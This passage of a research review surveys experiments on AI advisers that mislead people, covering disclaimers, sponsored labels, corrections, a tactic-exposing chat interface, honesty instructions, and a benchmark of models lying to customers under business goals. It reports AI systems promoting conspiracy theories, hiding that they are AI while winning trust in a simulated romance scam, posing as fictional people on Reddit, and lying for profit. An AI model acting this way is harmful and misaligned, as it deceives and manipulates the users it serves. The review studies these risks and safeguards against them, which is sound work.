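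Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a much more specific disclosure. They asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book to receive, and randomly made a fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61% did. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 56% still chose one, and the reduction was not significant.

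A sponsored book may be just as enjoyable as any other, so these readers had less reason to resist than a saver facing higher fees. Many also failed to connect the label with the chatbot's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues asked people which books the chatbot had favoured and scored each person by the share of their answers that were right, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 18% without labels and only 35% with them.

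Disclosure helped consumers in Erlei's market experiment, where they learned the AI's objective and could choose a different expert. A saver who learns only that the bank might profit doesn't know the chatbot's objective or where to find a better one. People learn even less when they are told only that the advice came from an AI, and in the dice experiment by Leib and colleagues, this disclosure had no effect on how people responded to advice to cheat.

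### Showing how often the AI is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested disclosing the adviser's accuracy instead of its interests. The 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five episodes, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They could win $3 if their final guess for a randomly drawn episode was right.

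The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right in 56% of 132 episodes. The researchers selected episodes to create a poor adviser that was right in one case out of five, a mediocre one right in two, and a good one right in three. About half the participants learned their adviser's score before deciding whether to switch.

How useful that score is depends on how well the participant can judge the transcripts. Suppose a participant guesses at random and the AI, which is right with probability *q*, names a different contestant. The participant's guess is then right with probability (1 − *q*)/2. With the poor adviser, the participant has a 40% chance of being right and the AI has a 20% chance, so switching is a mistake. With the good adviser, the chances are 20% and 60%, so switching is clearly right. The mediocre adviser would help a random guesser a little (30% and 40%), but people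 who can judge the transcripts better than chance have less to gain from it.

When participants knew the adviser's score, the good adviser made them more accurate, the mediocre one made no significant difference, and the poor one did no harm. When the score was hidden, participants relied on the poor adviser so much that they became less accurate than they had been alone. Hiding the good adviser's score made no difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm to high expectations, since participants thought the weaker advisers were better than they were.

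This is strong evidence that people can use accuracy figures, but the figures were unusually informative. They described the same episodes that participants were judging, whereas a real assistant's score would come from other questions. The AI's errors were also mistakes, not lies. A good score could even help an adviser that lies only when it has something to gain. When Jones and colleagues gave people feedback, a good record helped the AI.

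### Warnings, corrections and checks

Many chatbots carry a short disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this disclaimer, among other safeguards, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a misleading one, written with ChatGPT, arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The second version of the misleading article cited invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated how much they agreed with various claims, for example that these tax cuts would help all of society.

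The misleading article changed people's views by a similar amount whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. In the first experiment, some participants saw the disclaimer after the article, while others first read a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and produce false claims. The passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but neither safeguard significantly reduced the article's influence. Judging by the paper's test statistics, the article kept about 90% of its influence in both cases.

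The second experiment used a longer passage warning that AI can invent statistics, quotes and research, as the article then did. About 70% of the article's influence remained, but the reduction was still not statistically significant. A correction after the article left about 57% of the influence. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. With both the warning and the correction, about 24% remained, which was statistically indistinguishable from none.

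Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warnings failed because readers did not know enough about economics to find the flaws in the arguments. Readers who learn that AI can invent statistics still cannot tell which ones it invented. The correction supplied some of that knowledge but did not go through the article claim by claim, which may be why it worked less well than the point-by-point corrections in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

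People can also look for a correction themselves. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each participant asked it one question and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

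Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. Trust fell only among people who clicked; the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. People who choose to check may be more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button may have had less effect than a comparison of clickers and non-clickers suggests. The compulsory button avoids this problem but would be tiresome after every answer.

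Checking tools may also go unused for other reasons. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2,040 people each judged whether a statement was true, and some could ask an algorithm for help. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that only a minority of those who had the choice asked. Those who did almost always followed the algorithm's answer.

### Exposing manipulation during the conversation

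A correction that arrives after the conversation may be too late for someone who has already acted on the advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) therefore tested DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. They asked 488 people to seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM.

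After the AI's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the AI's behaviour over the whole conversation.

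People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the AI was promoting. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the AI as less well-intentioned (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and were less likely to say they would act on its advice.

However, few of them confronted the AI. They continued the conversation without resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%. People seem able to discount what an adviser tells them without arguing with it.

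DISARM did far better than the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, perhaps because it gave people a reason to reject the advice. A label indicates that somebody paid for a recommendation, which may still be good, whereas DISARM explained how a particular sentence was influencing the reader and for what purpose. However, Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of the interface together, so the opening announcement might account for much of the effect.

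DISARM relied on the AI to record, before writing each reply, which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the interface displayed this information. This is the main obstacle to using DISARM, because a company that wanted its chatbot to mislead customers would not supply the information. Smith and colleagues also had a separate AI identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels agreed with those of two human readers only slightly more often than expected by chance. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

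### Making the adviser more honest

All these safeguards leave the adviser free to mislead and rely on the listener to resist. Costello and colleagues tried restricting the adviser in their third conspiracy experiment, which had 818 participants. GPT-4o again argued for or against a theory the participant was unsure about, but the researchers now instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

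With the instruction, the AI raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 11.9 points in the earlier experiment, which used the same model without the instruction. The share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. When it argued against a theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The instruction therefore reduced the AI's ability to promote the theories by more than 60% but had little or no effect on its ability to debunk them.

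The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the AI did argue for the theory but was less convincing, and belief rose by roughly 8 points. If the AI had always argued for the theory, the instruction would have removed only about a third of the effect.

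The rest came largely from paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as suggestive facts without their context. Checking each claim for accuracy would not catch this.

A company that wants to mislead its customers will not tell its chatbot to be accurate, so protection against such a company has to come from the model itself. In the fourth experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to invent evidence, but it mostly refused. When asked to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63% and declined the task in 16%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

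Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the conspiracy theories in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers were able to build a capable model that resisted such instructions, but a dishonest company could have chosen one of these three instead. The resistance may not extend to more ordinary lies. A model may recognise a request to promote a well-known falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, more easily than a request to recommend a slightly overpriced fund. GPT-5 mini, an earlier and smaller OpenAI model, was quite effective at promoting the worse fund in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

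### Whether safeguards also weaken true advice

Critics of general warnings argue that they make people doubt everything an AI tells them, including what is true. This can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose a share *s* of an adviser's recommendations are true, and people choose between two options. If a warning lowers the follow rate by *d* for true and false advice alike, the share of correct choices changes by

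(1 − s)d − sd = (1 − 2s)d

If 90% of the advice is true, a warning that lowers the follow rate by 10 percentage points for true and false advice alike makes people right 8 points less often. To avoid lowering accuracy, the warning would have to reduce the follow rate for false advice at least nine times as much as for true advice. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so a warning could still be worthwhile where a few false recommendations would be disastrous, as in medicine.

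Some evidence suggests that general warnings also reduce trust in accurate information from AI. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-written as less accurate than the same headlines labelled as human-written, whether or not they were true. In their own experiments, warning passages about AI lowered trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false article. They did not test the same warning with a true article, so its effect on belief in accurate articles is unknown.

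DISARM might also make people reject good advice from an honest AI. Smith and colleagues could not test this, because every participant talked to a manipulative one. Trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used DISARM. A version with an unreliable detector would tag many honest replies and might do more harm than good.

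The objection that safeguards also put people off good advice does not apply to every safeguard. Knowing the AI's accuracy made participants in the game-show experiment rely less on the poor and mediocre advisers but not on the good one. The accuracy instruction given to GPT-4o weakened its false arguments far more than its true ones. Disclosing the bank's interest put investors off neither good nor bad advice, so it is a poor counterexample.

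### Lessons for honest assistants

The table shows how much of the harm remained with each safeguard. For the sponsored books, the harm is the percentage of people who chose one, minus the 20% expected by chance. The experiments measured different things, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Safeguard | Experiment | Harm remaining | Was the reduction significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
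| Disclosing the bank's interest | Greubel and colleagues | 97% | No |
| ChatGPT's disclaimer | Spearing and colleagues | 90% | No |
| Discrediting AI in advance | Spearing and colleagues | 89% and 70% | No |
| Labels and a warning on sponsored books | Salvi and colleagues | 86% | No |
| Correction afterwards | Spearing and colleagues | 57% | Yes |
| Instruction to be accurate | Costello and colleagues | 38% | Yes |
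| Discrediting AI and correction | Spearing and colleagues | 24% | Yes |
| Exposing tactics during the chat | Smith and colleagues | 22% | Yes |

Developers should build honesty into the adviser where they can, because it protects people who suspect nothing and never click on a warning. GPT-5.2's refusals are the best evidence that an adviser can be made honest even when its instructions encourage dishonesty. But the overall impression has to be honest as well as each sentence, or the assistant will mislead through its choice of which true claims to present, as GPT-4o did when it could use only accurate claims.

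Corrections are most useful when they address the particular claim and arrive before the decision. For example, a bank's chatbot could show both funds' fees, calculated by a separate program, next to its recommendation. The saver would then see the fees without having to choose to check, which about half of the people in the health experiment did not do. The correction also need not come from a better AI than the adviser. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o misled people, then corrected its own false claims once it was instructed to be honest.

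An assistant should also show how accurate it is on the kind of question the user is asking. One overall score could mislead, since a chatbot may be excellent at explaining what an index fund is but poor at comparing fees. The figure should come from someone other than the company selling the product, because that company has a reason to inflate it.

The case for matching an assistant's tone to its certainty is more indirect. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false health claims more credible, so style can give claims credibility that the facts do not justify. If an assistant sounds equally sure whether it is guessing or certain, people also lack information they need to decide how far to trust it. However, neither Liao and Sundar nor the others tested an assistant whose tone varied with its certainty, and people may not respond to stated confidence as designers expect.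 *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people distrusted an AI lie detector more when it was more certain that someone was lying.

Regulators could also check recommendations directly. Greubel and colleagues propose that when two products offer the same benefits, but one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records a reason specific to the customer. An auditor could apply this rule to Fund B without working out what the chatbot believed or intended. Customer complaints would be a weak substitute, because investors were nearly as satisfied with the undisclosed chatbot when it promoted the worse fund (3.75 out of 5) as when it promoted the better one (4.08).

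## How far the results apply outside the laboratory

In most experiments so far, people spent less than an hour with an adviser and discussed questions chosen by a researcher. Outside the laboratory, people pick their own advisers, can stop consulting them and sometimes know them for years. Field studies include some of these conditions, but few involve lies.

### A week of texting with a hidden AI

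In a romance scam, criminals befriend someone online, build trust over weeks and then push the victim into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could win that kind of trust. For a week, 22 volunteers, most from a university community, texted two partners every day. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed never to admit that it was an AI.

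Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020), and was not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076) or for a scale of trust in online communication (p = 0.085). In the trust games, people expected less goodwill from an AI than from a person, but they knew when they were dealing with an AI. These low expectations seem to depend on that knowledge, so an AI that hides its identity can avoid them. One participant suspected they were talking to an AI and asked, but believed its denial.

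On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about 10 participants (46%) and the human about 4 (18%). With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain. An exact test on those numbers gives a p-value from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have found the AI's app more useful.

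The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and far stronger motives. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) therefore overstates the result by calling the staff scammers. The study suggests that an AI can win more trust than a briefly trained person over a week of texting, but not that it would do better than a professional scammer.

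The distinction between human and AI liars may be less clear in real fraud, where many victims are probably already reading lies that a person and an AI wrote together. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked in scam operations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

### Calls to real customers

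The best-known field experiment on hidden AI callers, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates modern chatbots. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told this were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

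Later field experiments found smaller effects of disclosure. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 Chinese truck drivers to offer them work. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech made them more likely to respond, even when the chatbot had identified itself. The smaller effect does not show that people have become more tolerant of AI callers, because Xu and colleagues measured responses, while Luo and colleagues measured purchases.

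These effects seem surprising because labels made little or no difference to persuasion in the text experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that customers who dislike chatbots can hang up before hearing the offer, whereas participants in an experiment usually have to read or listen to the end. Disclosure could therefore protect people from a lying caller by shortening the conversation, but it would also make them miss honest offers. Neither experiment tested whether disclosure made people better at telling honest offers from dishonest ones.

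Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debt collection calls, which ask people to give up money. A Chinese consumer lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to an AI caller for four days before human callers took over, and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had. The human callers who took over closed most of the gap, but a year later the borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid about 1% less than those called only by humans.

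In the first conversation, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. This fits the view that people feel less obligation to a machine. But the AI had an obviously synthetic voice and chose its replies by sorting what the borrower said into seven categories, so part of the gap must come from its limited skill. Choi and colleagues note that the callers in the 2019 experiment offered an attractive loan renewal, which is much easier to sell than repayment.

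### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A company that controls a popular chatbot could also try to mislead people who have not asked for advice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a related form of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

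The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In an imaginary referendum, those effects would change the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The biased chatbot's influence was limited mainly by how rarely it brought up basic income. About 40% of the people who used it never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. Most of the other 60% saw only a few passing remarks. If the chatbot influenced only that 60%, its average effect on them was still just 0.06 standard deviations.

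This result is reassuring about lies that a chatbot slips into unrelated conversations, but less so about lies told to someone who raised the subject, such as a saver who asks which of two funds is cheaper. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly favourable to it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot was told to give one-sided arguments but was not told to lie, and the experiment had no human persuaders.

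The most notorious field experiment did involve lies. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some also tailored their arguments to the other person's age, gender and politics, which another AI had guessed from that person's earlier posts.

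The Reddit forum's members had not agreed to take part in the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and later said the results would remain unpublished.

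The experiment's results are weak evidence. They were reported only in a preliminary write-up that the researchers removed from public view, so other scientists have not been able to scrutinise a full paper. The researchers wrote no comments of their own, so there were no human comments with the same invented identities for comparison. A reader who changed their mind might have been responding to the false life story or to the argument beside it. The experiment does show that AI accounts can claim personal experiences for months in a busy public forum. Readers have almost no way to check such a claim, and an AI can make it only while people believe it is human.

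### Following advice without trusting it

Employees may get false advice from a chatbot their employer provides. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work computer with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as to choose a password of three or four characters or turn off the screen lock.

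Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 of the 28 bad-advice tasks for which the researchers could classify their trust, compared with 8 of 42 good-advice tasks. One participant wrote that they would not rely on a chatbot to secure a computer, but had just opened two risky network ports because the chatbot told them to. Ratings of trust can therefore overstate how well people are protected against bad advice.

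The set-up also encouraged obedience. Participants had written instructions to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice, had no internet access to check that advice, and were not using their own computer. Lit and colleagues did not include a human adviser, and a co-worker from the IT department might have got the same compliance.

### Which way the artificial conditions push the results

Human liars outside the laboratory choose when to lie, and those who lie for a living have practice. In most experiments, human advisers had to defend whatever a random draw gave them, and the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that this made their lies less persuasive. Experiments with instructed lies therefore probably overstate the AI's advantage over people who lie by choice. They also don't measure how often an adviser would choose to lie, so the rate at which people follow instructed lies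 indicates the damage from each lie, not the total damage.

Small stakes probably exaggerate the AI's lead too. Participants typically risked a small bonus, and with more to lose they would probably check advice more carefully, whether it came from an AI or a person. But higher stakes would also make human advisers try harder. A salesperson whose commission is worth a month's rent will put more effort into persuading a customer than an online worker competing for £10, whereas a chatbot's arguments don't improve when more money is at stake.

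Consent forms, by contrast, may lead experiments to understate how often AI and human advisers mislead people. In the conspiracy experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the form told participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, which could make them more suspicious than they would be at home. The understatement may be greater for AI, because people outside the laboratory use chatbots that have already helped them many times. But it is unlikely to be large, because general warnings had little effect in tests by Spearing and colleagues and others.

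Using amateur persuaders inflates the AI's lead, consistent with the objection about skill, but does not account for all of it. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders, including the champion debaters. But text experiments probably overstate the AI's advantage, since financial advisers and doctors usually talk to people face to face.

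Developers have also replaced most of the models in these experiments. Some newer models are more persuasive, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when it promoted conspiracy theories, and others refuse to mislead people, as GPT-5.2 usually did. An AI that complies with a request to mislead people is therefore probably more persuasive today than the older results suggest, but a given model may be less likely to comply.

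### Why economists avoid deceiving participants

Researchers could make some experiments more realistic by lying to participants, for example by telling them that a biased chatbot is impartial. Experimental economists do not allow this. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who describes such deception as "factually banned" in economics laboratories. The ban is a social norm, though some journals enforce it by rejecting offending papers without review.

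Economists have two main reasons for the rule. First, people who suspect a trick behave differently. For example, they may not respond to payments they doubt are real. Second, people who discover that one researcher lied to them may distrust the next one, which damages other experiments. The second problem has grown because the same online participants now take part in many studies.

Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have no such rule. Collins describes an experiment in which the "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 75% of them correct. In another, researchers told participants that a real model was 85% accurate, when it was only about 71% accurate. These methods give researchers precise control over an adviser's errors, but they work only if participants believe what they are told. Many people in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did not believe even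 a true statement about who was advising them.

Economists can still study lies under this rule. A sender who recommends the worse option is lying to the receiver, but the experimenter is not, as long as the game's rules that both players read are true. Experimenters can also leave out information. In the index-fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues gave some investors a chatbot without mentioning that a bank had an interest in their choice. Telling those investors that the chatbot was impartial would have broken the rule.

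Experimenters who do not deceive participants find it harder to separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of its label, because the full design requires some false labels. In the dice experiment, Leib and colleagues partly solved this problem by truthfully telling some participants that there was a 50% chance the advice came from a human and a 50% chance it came from an AI. This hides the source, but it cannot lead participants to believe that AI advice came from a human, or the reverse.

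The rule also makes it hard to study people who suspect nothing. To do so, Gressel et al. and Lit et al. had to mislead their participants and explain afterwards. But the consumers in Erlei's markets knew that an expert could cheat them. People in economists' experiments may therefore be more cautious than the people a scammer or a dishonest bank deals with.

### How often AI advisers lie without instructions

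A chatbot may lie to benefit the company that runs it, even if nobody has told it to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test of this, KnownLieBench, in which AI models played customer-service agents handling cases such as a refund owed to a customer's card. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and counted only the cases it answered correctly. They then gave the model a private business goal that favoured refusing the customer, without mentioning lying. In a separate version, they told it to refuse and to give a false explanation.

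The table shows how often some of the 18 models made false claims to customers who were owed something, averaged over three versions of the test that varied how trusting the customers were.

| Model | Lied with only a business goal | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
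| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |
| All 18 models | 24–25% | 69% |

How often a chatbot lies without being told to depends heavily on the model. If a company gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a cost-cutting goal, the chatbot may lie to half of the customers the company owes money. Gemini 2.5 Flash lies just as often when told to but far less often otherwise, so tests that instruct models to lie would not reveal this difference. The percentages are not rates for everyday use, because every test case gave the model a reason to lie and most questions that people ask a chatbot do not.

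Even a chatbot that lies often can be hard to disbelieve. Suppose half of the customers who ask for a refund are owed one, and the chatbot correctly refuses all the others. If it falsely refuses a share *l* of those who are owed, the chance that any particular refusal is false is

*l* / (1 + *l*)

One refusal in five would be false at the average rate of about 25%, and about one in three at 53%. In both cases, a customer who knows nothing else should think the refusal is probably correct but could be false, so it makes sense to check the policy.

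The customers in KnownLieBench were AI models that could look up the policy. The researchers set each customer's level of trust, which affected how likely it was to check. The least trusting customers caught 72% of the lies told without instruction by the 11 models that lied most, and the most trusting caught 32%. These figures are weak evidence of how often people would catch such lies, and people rarely noticed the lies in the experiments on conspiracy theories and medical decisions.

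Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used a simpler conflict of interest. A model saw a random number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, who had to guess the number. The receiver did best by guessing correctly, but the model did best if the guess was too high by an amount *b*.

Economic theory predicts that a self-interested adviser will be vague in this situation, because a receiver who knows about the conflict will not believe a precise claim. With *b* = 0.12, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is low or high. To find the dividing line *t*, note that the receiver will guess the middle of whichever range the adviser names, which is *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. When the number is exactly *t*, the adviser must be indifferent between those guesses, so its ideal guess, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

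*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b* = 0.26

The models instead usually stated a precise number, adding *b* to the one they saw, so a model that saw 0.50 would say 0.62. Telling them that honesty was important made almost no difference, but when *b* was zero they reported the number exactly. The receiver was a computer program that had learned from many messages how much each model exaggerated, and it subtracted that amount. In Sobel's terms, the models lied without deceiving it. A person who took 0.62 at face value would overestimate the number by 0.12, which is exactly the error that suited the model's goal.

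Neither test put human employees in the same position, so neither shows whether AI advisers lie more often than people. Gneezy's senders lied between 17% and 52% of the time, which overlaps with the range for the models, but their game had different stakes and no employer. Erlei's markets, where Claude cheated far more than the human experts, allow a more direct comparison. It is still uneven, because Claude had instructions to maximise its payoff and the human experts could pursue other goals.
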